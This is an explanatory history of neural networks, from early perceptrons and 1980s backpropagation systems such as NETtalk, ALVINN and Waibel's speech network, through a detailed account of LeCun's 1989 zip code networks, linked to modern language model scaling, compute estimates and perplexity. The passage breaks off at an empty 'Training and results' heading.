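# Large networks and large datasets from LeCun's 1989 digit reader to modern language models

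## How a neural network learns and what its size means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, trained one to read handwritten zip codes. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are far larger neural networks, but developers still use the same basic method. They train a large network on a large dataset by a procedure called gradient descent, with little hand-designed processing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly describes modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data and using most other techniques to harness the result.

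People disagree about how much of this was already in place in 1989 and what role sheer size played in what came later. Both disputes depend on a few technical ideas.

### One unit, one update

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and the size of a network usually means how many of them it has. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, later layers take the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what their units should output; training determines that. Without the curve, any stack of layers could be replaced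 by a single layer of weighted sums.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. For example, a single unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.4 and −0.8, and a bias of 0 has a total of 0.4 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 = 0. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−x) turns this total into an output of 0.5. If the correct answer is 1, the loss is ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

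Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the slope of the curve at this point is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Their product, −0.125, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the total. Each weight affects the total in proportion to its input, so its derivative is −0.125 times that input. The bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1. The researcher picks the learning rate, here 1, which scales each step.

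| Parameter | Before | Derivative of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first input (1) | 0.4 | −0.125 | 0.525 |
| Weight on the second input (0.5) | −0.8 | −0.0625 | −0.7375 |
| Bias | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

With the new parameters, the same inputs give an output of about 0.57, and the loss falls from 0.125 to about 0.093. Training repeats this kind of step many times over many examples.

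Backpropagation calculates derivatives for hidden units, which have no correct output to compare with their actual output. Suppose the second input, 0.5, came from a hidden unit in the layer below. The derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's output is −0.125 × −0.8 = 0.1, so a higher output would increase the loss. If a hidden unit feeds several others, each contributes a derivative, and their sum is used in place of the −0.5 from the output unit. The same arithmetic then gives the derivatives for the hidden unit's own weights, and the process repeats down to the bottom layer. One forward pass and one backward pass give a derivative for every parameter in the network. Changing each parameter slightly in turn and measuring the loss would take a million forward passes for a million parameters.

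Gradient descent can in principle get stuck at a setting where every small step increases the error, even though a better setting exists further away. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely saw this in practice, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections gave gradient descent a way around the problem. This 1986 finding hinted that networks larger than a task requires are easier to train, but it concerned only how well a network fits its training examples.

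### Test sets and overfitting

A network can fit its training examples well just by storing them. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as a test set, and they call performance on these generalization. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, such as who is whose aunt, and it answered the remaining four correctly, though four examples is a very small test. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a language model predicts.

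A network overfits when it does well on the training set and badly on the test set. Krogh and Hertz's *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* attributes this to training a very complex network on examples that contain too little information. With enough parameters, a network can reproduce any labels on a small training set, including wrong ones, so its success there is no evidence that it has found a pattern.

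*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) estimates how many training examples a network needs to perform well on new ones. It measures the network's capacity by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the network can label in every possible yes-or-no combination, given suitable weights. This dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, W. Let ε be the tolerated share of errors on new examples, and N the number of units. If the network fits nearly all of a training set of on the order of (W/ε) log(N/ε) examples, its error rate on new ones will almost certainly stay within ε. For networks with one hidden layer, any learning method that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will fail on some kinds of data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a network therefore needs about W/ε examples. For 90% accuracy that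 means ten per weight, or 100,000 examples for a network with 10,000 weights. Baum and Haussler noted that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb and that it seemed to work fairly well.

However, the part of the result that counts against large networks is a worst case, covering every learning method and the least convenient data. Real images and text may be easier, or gradient descent may tend to find simple solutions even in a network that could represent complicated ones. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles found evidence of this tendency in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000). They fitted 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of order 20 matched the points but did badly between them, as the theory would suggest. A network with 151 weights, seven times the number of points, gave a good curve. On seven larger tasks, with 100 to 1,000 training examples each,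 they tried networks of up to 800 hidden units and used early stopping, halting training when performance on held-out examples was best. Oversized networks did worse on only three of these tasks, and only slightly.

Caruana and colleagues explained that training starts from small weights, which can express only smooth, simple functions, and that large weights take many updates to develop. A big network therefore passes through much the same stages as a small one, and one can stop training at one of those stages. The effect depended on the training method, since large networks did overfit when trained with conjugate gradient, a faster algorithm. These experiments were small by later standards, but they show that larger networks do not necessarily overfit more, a finding that Caruana and colleagues still had to present as contrary to the conventional wisdom of their field.

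### Training compute

Parameters are one measure of scale and data another. Training compute combines them: it is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is now the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training.

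The single unit above shows where the 6 comes from. On the way forward, the unit multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. On the way back, the computer multiplies −0.125 by the input to get the weight's derivative and adds it to a running sum over examples, which takes two more. It also multiplies −0.125 by the weight to get the number for the unit below and adds that to the numbers from other units, which takes the last two. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same split for whole matrices of weights, 2 forward and 4 backward. The update takes little computation because it happens only once per batch, and in most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues a batch held about 524,000 tokens.

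The largest models in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had 1.5 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so one pass over 23 billion tokens with such a model would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about two and a half days. A second pass over the same text would double the total, because the calculation counts every token processed, including repeats.

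The rule is still standard. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) taught it in a March lecture at the University of Washington, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses the same factor of 6 with an added term for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention does arithmetic that involves no parameters, and the amount of this arithmetic grows with the length of the text. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, it exceeds the rest only when the number of tokens in the text is more than eight times the width of the model's layers, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. For mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of parameters used per token, because these models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. The rule also fails for networks like LeCun's of 1989, which use the same parameter in many places on each image, so connections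 must be counted instead.

The definition of N also varies. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, while *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) leaves those out but includes the final layer, which produces the predictions. The difference hardly matters when comparing networks whose sizes differ by a factor of a thousand or a million.

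### Log-perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

Suppose a text begins "The clerk" and continues "read the envelope", with each word a single token. A model gave "read" a probability of 1/8, "the" 1/2 and "envelope" 1/4. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Here it is exactly 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0, and a model that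 gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have one of 10.8.

The number is meaningful only for a particular test text and a particular way of cutting it into tokens. Longer tokens are fewer and harder to guess, so two models can differ in loss per token while predicting the text equally well. OpenAI's figures of November 2026 avoid part of this problem because, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), they are scores for 13 of the company's models on one fixed set of held-out data from its own code. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) objects that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. It leaves out post-training, the later stage that shapes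 what the model does with what it has learned, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

### What "the same recipe" can mean

The claim that modern AI is the neural network of the 1980s made bigger can be about method, about what researchers believed, or about causes. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Researchers still train neural networks by the same basic method they used in 1986. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes pretraining as setting the parameters at random, predicting each token, computing the loss, backpropagating it and adjusting the parameters. Apart from the tokens, these steps are the same as in 1986. Other things have changed, including the architecture, the loss and the exact update rule.

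One can also mean that researchers believed all along that size was what mattered. The evidence for that has to come from what they wrote and did at the time, not from the later success of large networks. The theory of overfitting gave them a respectable reason to think the opposite. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as saying that "people did not believe in data" in the years before ImageNet, her 2009 collection of 14 million labelled images. Some researchers disagreed with the prevailing view, and finding out how many would take historical research.

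The hardest claim to establish is the causal one, that more of the same recipe produced the later abilities, because data, hardware and methods all improved together. In its favour, Understanding AI reports few architectural differences between LeCun's networks of the 1990s and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, while parameters rose from 60,000 to 60 million. Against it, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a large network by gradient descent, so whether this progress departs from the recipe depends partly on how broadly one defines the recipe.

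### What a threshold can mean

Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The usual evidence is a graph in which a test score stays near zero and then climbs steeply as training compute grows, though it is less clear what the climb means.

When a larger model suddenly scores much higher on a task, the jump may come only from how the task is scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently, solves about 0.1% of problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% about 60%. The score rises sharply even though the model has improved steadily. If the underlying skill had jumped, accuracy on a single step would also jump between one model size and the next, and finer scoring would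 not smooth it out.

A third meaning is that an ability needs some minimum amount of compute, say 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the training method. Neither kind of jump would show that such a minimum exists. Better training methods can reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress, and the figure would be wrong if even one model gained the ability with less. An ability could also have a minimum and still improve gradually above it.

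A smooth loss curve is not enough to decide between these. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss, measured as log-perplexity, falls along a regular curve as models, data and compute grow, but we can predict the loss without knowing what a model will be able to do at that loss. When OpenAI published its figures, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Lawmakers use "compute threshold" in another sense, to mean the amount of training compute at which a rule starts to apply. Such a rule doesn't require any kind of jump, only that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

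## The first practical neural networks, 1957 to 1989

The idea that a big enough network might become intelligent is older than backpropagation. In 1951, the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky built a learning machine of about 40 artificial neurons, and he hoped that a much larger one "might get lucky" and learn to picture things. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces Minsky's 1981 explanation of why he stopped. He said that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and he could not afford to build such a machine. Minsky was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but researchers in the 1980s also complained about cost in papers written at the time.

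### The perceptron and its limits

In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed the perceptron, a unit that uses a threshold in place of the smooth curve. It outputs 1 if its weighted total exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Its training rule changes the weights and threshold only after a mistake. If the unit outputs 0 when the answer is 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold. If the unit outputs 1 when the answer is 0, the rule does the reverse. If some choice of weights gets every training example right, the rule finds one after a finite number of mistakes.

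The perceptron learning rule needs a correct answer for each unit it trains, so it cannot train hidden units. Gradient descent could not train them either, because a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on it. Rosenblatt's larger perceptrons therefore had a first layer of fixed random weights and learned only in the output layer, according to *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022). Rosenblatt's team built a perceptron machine, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors and 512 units in the fixed layer. In 1962 Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating errors" through a hidden layer, but he had no general method for doing so.

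Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied what such machines could compute with any amount of training. A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires it to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input must be able to turn the unit on by itself, so each weight must exceed the threshold. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. The two weights together exceed twice the threshold, and therefore the threshold itself, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

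A fixed layer of detectors gets around this, since one detector can receive both inputs. Minsky and Papert mainly asked how much of an image each detector must cover. To tell whether the number of black points is odd, at least one detector must cover the whole image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, some detector must cover a number of points that grows without limit as the image grows. A perceptron could therefore succeed on a small image and fail on a large one, and adding more detectors of the same kind would not help. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with several trained layers would be no more fruitful, but they presented this as an intuition that others should test.

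Many people later blamed the book for ending the first period of neural network research. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, writes that it "supposedly extinguished" the field. In a 1988 essay, reproduced as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the neural network researchers' version of the story, in which readers took the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had proved something much narrower. The dates also count against blaming the book. Liu puts the start of the decline around 1965, when the main research groups were already moving to other work, and Schmidhuber points out that researchers in the Soviet Union and Japan had trained networks with hidden layers before 1969.

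### Training the hidden layers

In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the neocognitron, a network for recognizing shapes. It alternates two kinds of layer. In the first, each unit detects a feature, such as a short line, in one small patch of the image, and copies of the unit detect the same feature in other patches. In the second, each unit responds if the feature appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood, so a slight shift of the image makes little difference. Later pairs of layers combine these features into larger ones. The neocognitron learned its features without labelled examples, by strengthening whichever units responded most to a pattern. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues noted that their zip code reader resembled the neocognitron but used backpropagation.

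The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation, although Understanding AI notes that they were not the first to discover the basic idea. The paper used small problems. In one, a network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six bits was symmetrical about its middle, which took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. Each hidden unit ended up with weights in the ratio 1:2:4 on one side of the middle and matching weights with opposite signs on the other, so the weighted inputs summed to zero only when the row was symmetrical.

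In an epilogue to the 1988 reissue of their book, Minsky and Papert doubted that results on small problems would carry over to large ones. The symmetry network illustrates the difficulty. If its solution is extended from 6 bits to 32, the weights have to keep doubling until the largest is 32,768 times the smallest, and the number of possible rows grows from 64 to over four billion.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig had a similar experience as a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1980s. After a talk by Hinton, he and his fellow students programmed a network that learned exclusive-or. It then ran for a night and a day on their first real problem without settling on an answer, and they went back to hand-written rules. In an interview that Liu reproduces, Norvig blamed the failure mainly on a lack of computing power.

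Le Cun and colleagues, by contrast, found that backpropagation scaled far better on their digit images than its results on smaller, artificial problems had suggested. They attributed the short training time partly to redundancy in real data. This is a serious reply to Minsky and Papert, because changing one pixel of a handwritten 7 almost never changes the correct answer, whereas changing one bit of a symmetrical row does. By then, three other groups had tried backpropagation on text, speech and road images.

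### NETtalk: from spelling to sound

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to convert English spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The network took in seven letters at a time and was trained to give the phoneme for the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter plus three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one was on at a time. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. Twenty-one outputs represented features of pronunciation, such as whether a sound is voiced, and five represented stress and syllable boundaries. The program chose the phoneme whose code was closest to the output, and a commercial speech synthesizer turned the phonemes into sound. The network had 18,629 parameters, made up of 18,320 connections and a threshold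 for each of the 309 units.

The first training text was 1,024 words transcribed from a recording of a first-grade child speaking. After 50 passes through the text, the network got 95% of the phonemes right, and it got 78% right on the child's next 439 words, which it had not seen. During training, its error fell roughly as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers later found power laws for language models, but they were comparing models and datasets of different sizes, whereas this one describes a single network training repeatedly on the same words.

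Sejnowski and Rosenberg varied the size of the network in another experiment, using the 1,000 most common words from a dictionary. Without hidden units, accuracy levelled off at 82%. Adding hidden units made learning faster and raised the final accuracy, which reached 98% with 120 units, the most they tried. That network got 77% of phonemes right on the full dictionary of 20,012 words without further training. A network with two hidden layers of 80 units each and about the same number of weights got 80%, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their number.

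Five passes through the whole dictionary raised the 120-unit network's accuracy to 90%, but by then it had seen every word. In a later test, which he did not publish as a paper, Sejnowski trained a network with an 11-letter window on 18,000 dictionary words and tested it on 2,000 others it had not seen. It got 92% of their phonemes right. This is still some way from reliable speech, since if errors were independent, only about 60% of six-letter words would come out entirely right.

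Sejnowski and Rosenberg calculated that the network could not simply have stored the dictionary. They added random changes to the weights and found that about four bits of precision per weight were enough. At that precision, the standard network's weights took up about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly two million. They wanted to use wider windows, which gave better results, but wrote that their computers limited them to small networks. A network with a seven-letter window already took a few days to train.

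### A time-delay network for speech

The sound that identifies a consonant can come slightly earlier or later in a recording, and an ordinary network would have to learn it separately at each position. *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that avoids this by sliding the same units along the recording. Its task was to distinguish B, D and G in spoken Japanese words.

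The input covered 150 milliseconds of sound, cut into 15 steps, with the energy in 16 frequency bands at each step. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer took three consecutive steps as input and applied the same weights at all 13 positions. Three units in the second hidden layer did the same with five consecutive steps of the first layer's output, and each output unit added up the evidence for one consonant over time. During training, backpropagation computed a separate change to each weight at each position, and the program applied the average change to every copy of that weight, a method called weight sharing. The layer sizes imply about 6,200 connections but only 521 parameters.

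Three professional announcers each recorded 5,240 words, half for training and half for testing. Waibel and colleagues trained a separate network for each speaker on about 800 examples. The networks identified 98.5% of 1,946 test sounds, compared with 93.7% for the group's best hidden Markov model, the leading statistical method for speech at the time. Waibel and colleagues warned that some of this gap may come from the different representations of sound the two methods used. Training the network took several days on a four-processor supercomputer, while the hidden Markov model took about an hour.

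Waibel and colleagues required their network to have few weights compared with the amount of training data, so that it would have to find regularities. In *Consonant Recognition by Modular Construction of Large Phonemic Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Waibel described adding P, T and K to the task. This doubled the number of consonants and tripled the number of connections, to about 18,000, and training took 18 days. He concluded that ever-larger single networks would soon be too much for the biggest supercomputers and would also need more training data.

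Waibel's solution was to build a large network out of small ones. He took a network trained on B, D and G and another trained on P, T and K, froze their first layers, added four new hidden units that he called "connectionist glue", and trained only the new units and the upper layers. After a little further training of all the weights together, the combined network was 98.6% correct, compared with 98.3% for the network trained as a whole, and took between a third and half the time to train. A network for all 18 consonants, built the same way, reached 96%. Waibel did not object to large networks in principle, but in 1988 he saw no practical way to train one from scratch.

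### ALVINN: steering from a camera

Pomerleau (1989) built *ALVINN*, a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, an 8 by 32 laser range finder image, and one unit for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right and one for the road's brightness. In training, the target activity was highest at the correct direction and fell off gradually on either side. In use, the van followed the most active steering output. Each layer was fully connected to the next, which implies about 36,700 parameters.

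Collecting enough photographs of real roads would have been laborious, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew artificial ones, with nearly 200 settings for features such as curvature, shadows and obstacles. He trained the network on 1,200 of these images. After 40 passes through them, it came within two steps of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial images. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. A hand-designed system at the university had driven the same route at twice the speed, but on a faster computer. The two approaches differed more in the labour they required, since training took half an hour, while the university's vision groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach a similar level. One path in good weather is a limited test, and Pomerleau wrote that fair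 comparisons would need other conditions.

ALVINN had about 30 parameters for every training image. In the same year, Baum and Haussler discussed a rule of thumb of ten examples per weight, which would have required about 367,000 images. The rule may exaggerate the shortage, because each image came with 46 target values and the artificial roads had a lot in common. The network followed a real path despite the shortage.

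Pomerleau also saw a difficulty in training on a human driver's behaviour, because someone who drives well never shows the network how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. He later developed ways to train from human drivers anyway. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that ALVINN could learn to drive by watching a person drive for under five minutes.

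### A digit reader with hand-made first layers

*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues at Bell Labs, described a program that used a neural network only for its last step. The program first straightened slanted digits and thinned the strokes to lines. It then slid 49 hand-designed templates, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image to find features such as horizontal strokes and the ends of lines. It combined the results into 18 maps and reduced each map to a grid of 3 by 5. A network with 40 hidden units learned to classify the digit from these 270 numbers.

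The data were about 10,000 digits from envelopes processed by the post office in Buffalo, New York. The system misread about 6% of them, or 1% if it could reject the 14% it was least sure of. When Denker and colleagues tried the classifiers on the raw pixels, the error rate was at least five times as high. They concluded that a network would not succeed without carefully engineered preprocessing, though they considered learning from a large database just as necessary.

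Denker and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable given their experiment, but LeCun's group at the same laboratory overturned it within a year. With an enlarged version of the same data, LeCun's group still slid small templates across the image but used backpropagation to set the numbers in them. The network that Denker and colleagues had tried on raw pixels had no such local structure.

### Which network was first?

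Several systems could be considered the first real-world application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who re-implemented LeCun's 1989 network in 2022, described it as the earliest he knew of, but several other candidates are older.

| Network | First reported | Input | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | By 1987 | Seven letters | 18,629 | 1,000 to 20,000 real words |
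| Time-delay network | October 1987 | Sound energy in 16 bands | 521 | About 800 real speech sounds |
| ALVINN | November 1988 | Camera and range finder images | About 36,700 | 1,200 artificial images |
| Denker's digit reader | 1988 | Hand-designed features | About 11,000 | Real digits from envelopes |

Denker's reader is excluded because only its last layers learned. The other three networks used backpropagation to train every layer, and all three came before the paper on LeCun's network, which appeared in late 1989. *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, a 1987 technical report by Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, described the time-delay network before the journal article of March 1989. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also mentioned other backpropagation networks for speech recognition and backgammon in 1987.

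One can defend Karpathy's statement with a strict definition of "end to end", but a definition strict enough to exclude the time-delay speech network for its data preparation would probably exclude LeCun's network too. The speech network received frequency bands instead of a raw recording, and people had marked by hand where each consonant was. For LeCun's network, Postal Service contractors had found the zip codes and separated the digits, and a program had scaled each digit to a standard size. A strict definition could also exclude NETtalk, because its output was a code based on phoneticians' categories and it needed a separate machine to produce sound.

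ALVINN is a stronger counterexample to Karpathy's claim. It used a single trained network to turn camera pixels into a steering direction, and it steered a real vehicle about a year before LeCun's paper, but it was not trained on real data. "Real-world application" could also mean a product in regular use, but none of these groups reported one. LeCun's network has a good claim to be the first trained entirely by backpropagation on images collected from a practical task and tested on other images from that task. ALVINN was earlier if the network only has to do something in the real world, and NETtalk and the time-delay network were also earlier if any task with real data counts.

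Schmidhuber credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, with the first successful deep networks in 1965. Their method trained the layers one after another, without backpropagation, and by 1971 it had produced a network with eight layers. In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, and he and a student did so in a network with two adjustable layers. Seppo Linnainmaa published backpropagation in 1970 as a general way of computing derivatives, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1982. In Schmidhuber's account, Rumelhart and colleagues showed by experiment that this known method produces useful hidden layers, once computers were about a thousand times cheaper than in 1970.

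Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, because his history features his own team's work prominently, but these particular claims concern other people and rest on dated publications. They show that the main components of LeCun's network existed before 1989. None of the systems from the 1960s and 1970s is an earlier application of backpropagation, however, because Ivakhnenko and Lapa did not use it and Amari's network was a demonstration on artificial pattern classes. The claim most relevant to Karpathy's statement is that Waibel combined sliding units, weight sharing and backpropagation in 1987. Schmidhuber says that LeCun's team improved this kind of network from 1989 on, especially for images.

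## LeCun's zip code networks of 1989

Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988, and by the end of the next year his group had described two networks for reading handwritten zip codes. They are easy to confuse, because the seven authors, the source of the digits and the year are the same. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, reported a network with 9,760 parameters in the journal *Neural Computation*. At the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), Le Cun and colleagues presented one with only 2,578. (LeCun then wrote his name as two words.)

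| | *Neural Computation* network | NIPS network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,256 | 4,635 |
| Connections | 64,660 | 98,442 |
| Parameters | 9,760 | 2,578 |
| Training digits | 7,291 handwritten | 7,291 handwritten, 2,549 printed |
| Test digits | 2,007 handwritten | 2,007 handwritten, 700 printed |
| Passes through the training set | 23 | 30 |
| Training time | 3 days on a Sun-4/260 | 3 days on a SPARCstation 1 |
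| Test error | 5.0% | 3.4% |

The second network had 50% more connections than the first but only a quarter as many parameters. LeCun's group did this on purpose, and their reasons are relevant to whether they were already pursuing large networks trained on large datasets.

### The digits and their preparation

The handwritten digits came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Many people had written them, with different pens and very different amounts of care. The group added printed digits in 35 fonts for the 2,578-parameter network, and the fonts in the test set did not appear in the training set.

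Postal Service contractors scanned the envelopes, converted the images to pure black and white, found the zip codes and cut them into single digits. Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged that some of these steps are very hard. Separating the digits would be fairly simple if handwritten digits didn't so often touch one another or have gaps. Many 5s in the data were missing a piece. Some digits were impossible to classify, and others were mislabeled.

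At this point a digit typically measured about 40 by 60 pixels. A program removed stray marks and shrank the digit to fit a square of 16 by 16 pixels without changing its proportions. Several old pixels fell into each new one, so the result had shades of grey, which the program scaled to run from −1 for white to +1 for black. The network did all the remaining processing, and all its connections were trainable, whereas the earlier reader by Denker and colleagues had hand-designed first layers.

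### Feature maps, weight sharing and subsampling

The 2,578-parameter network places the 16 by 16 image in the middle of a 28 by 28 plane so that small templates can overlap the edges of the digit. The first hidden layer, H1, has 2,304 units. If each unit had a weight for every point of the plane, plus a bias, H1 alone would need 2,304 × 785 parameters, or about 1.8 million. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalize.

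They therefore gave each unit only a 5 by 5 patch of the plane as input. Each unit then needs 25 weights and a bias, which reduces the layer to 2,304 × 26 = 59,904 parameters. They also divided the units into four groups of 576 and made all the units in a group use the same 26 parameters, so the layer needs only 4 × 26 = 104. The researchers credited this technique, called weight sharing, to a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. They argued that a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, partly because the strokes of a distorted digit may lie slightly away from their usual positions.

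The 576 units of a group form a 24 by 24 grid called a feature map, which records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Computing the map amounts to sliding a single template across the image, an operation known as convolution. The principle is the same in one dimension. Take a template with two weights, −1 and +1, and slide it along a row of five pixels in which a black stroke starts at the third:

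−1, −1, +1, +1, +1

At each position, multiply each pixel by its weight and add the results. The four totals are 0, 2, 0, 0, and the 2 marks the start of the stroke. If the stroke starts one pixel further left, the totals are 2, 0, 0, 0. The response is the same size and has moved with the stroke. (In the real network, a bias and a curve then act on each total.)

The next layer, H2, halves the resolution in each direction by averaging each 2 by 2 block of a feature map, which is called subsampling. In the one-dimensional example, averaging the totals in pairs gives 1, 0 for both rows, so the shift disappears. The tolerance is only partial, since a stroke that starts one pixel further right gives totals of 0, 0, 2, 0 and averages of 0, 1. Le Cun and colleagues reasoned that later layers need to know only roughly where a feature is, and that throwing away its exact position makes the network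 less sensitive to small distortions.

### Counting to 2,578

H3 and H4 repeat this pattern. H3 has 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units, and each unit takes input from a 5 by 5 patch at the same position in one or two of the H2 maps. Each of the four H2 maps feeds five H3 maps, which makes 20 links between maps. Each link has 25 weights and each H3 map has one bias, for a total of 20 × 25 + 12 = 512 parameters. H4 subsamples the H3 maps to 4 by 4. Each of the ten output units, one for each digit, has a bias and a weight for each of the 192 units in H4.

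Each unit in the subsampling layers has four equal weights. The published parameter count implies that each map has its own weight and bias, one of each.

| Layer | Units | Parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, convolution | 4 × 24 × 24 = 2,304 | 4 × 26 = 104 | 59,904 |
| H2, subsampling | 4 × 12 × 12 = 576 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2,880 |
| H3, convolution | 12 × 8 × 8 = 768 | 20 × 25 + 12 = 512 | 32,768 |
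| H4, subsampling | 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 | 12 × 2 = 24 | 960 |
| Output | 10 | 10 × 193 = 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | 3,850 | 2,578 | 98,442 |

The connection counts include each bias as a connection. Adding the 784 points of the input plane brings the number of units to 4,634. The published figure is 4,635, probably because it includes a unit with a constant output that supplies the biases.

The output layer has three quarters of the parameters but 2% of the connections. The two convolutional layers have 616 parameters between them, and these control 94% of the connections. Units in later layers depend on larger patches of the input plane. The patch is 5 by 5 for a unit in H1, 14 by 14 in H3 and 16 by 16 in H4, which is as large as the digit.

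As in Waibel's speech network, training combines the derivatives from every position that uses a shared weight. Each training image therefore contributes 576 terms to the derivative of each weight in H1. Neighbouring patches overlap, so these terms provide much less information than 576 separate examples would, but they help explain how fewer than 10,000 digits were enough to train the templates.

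### Training and results

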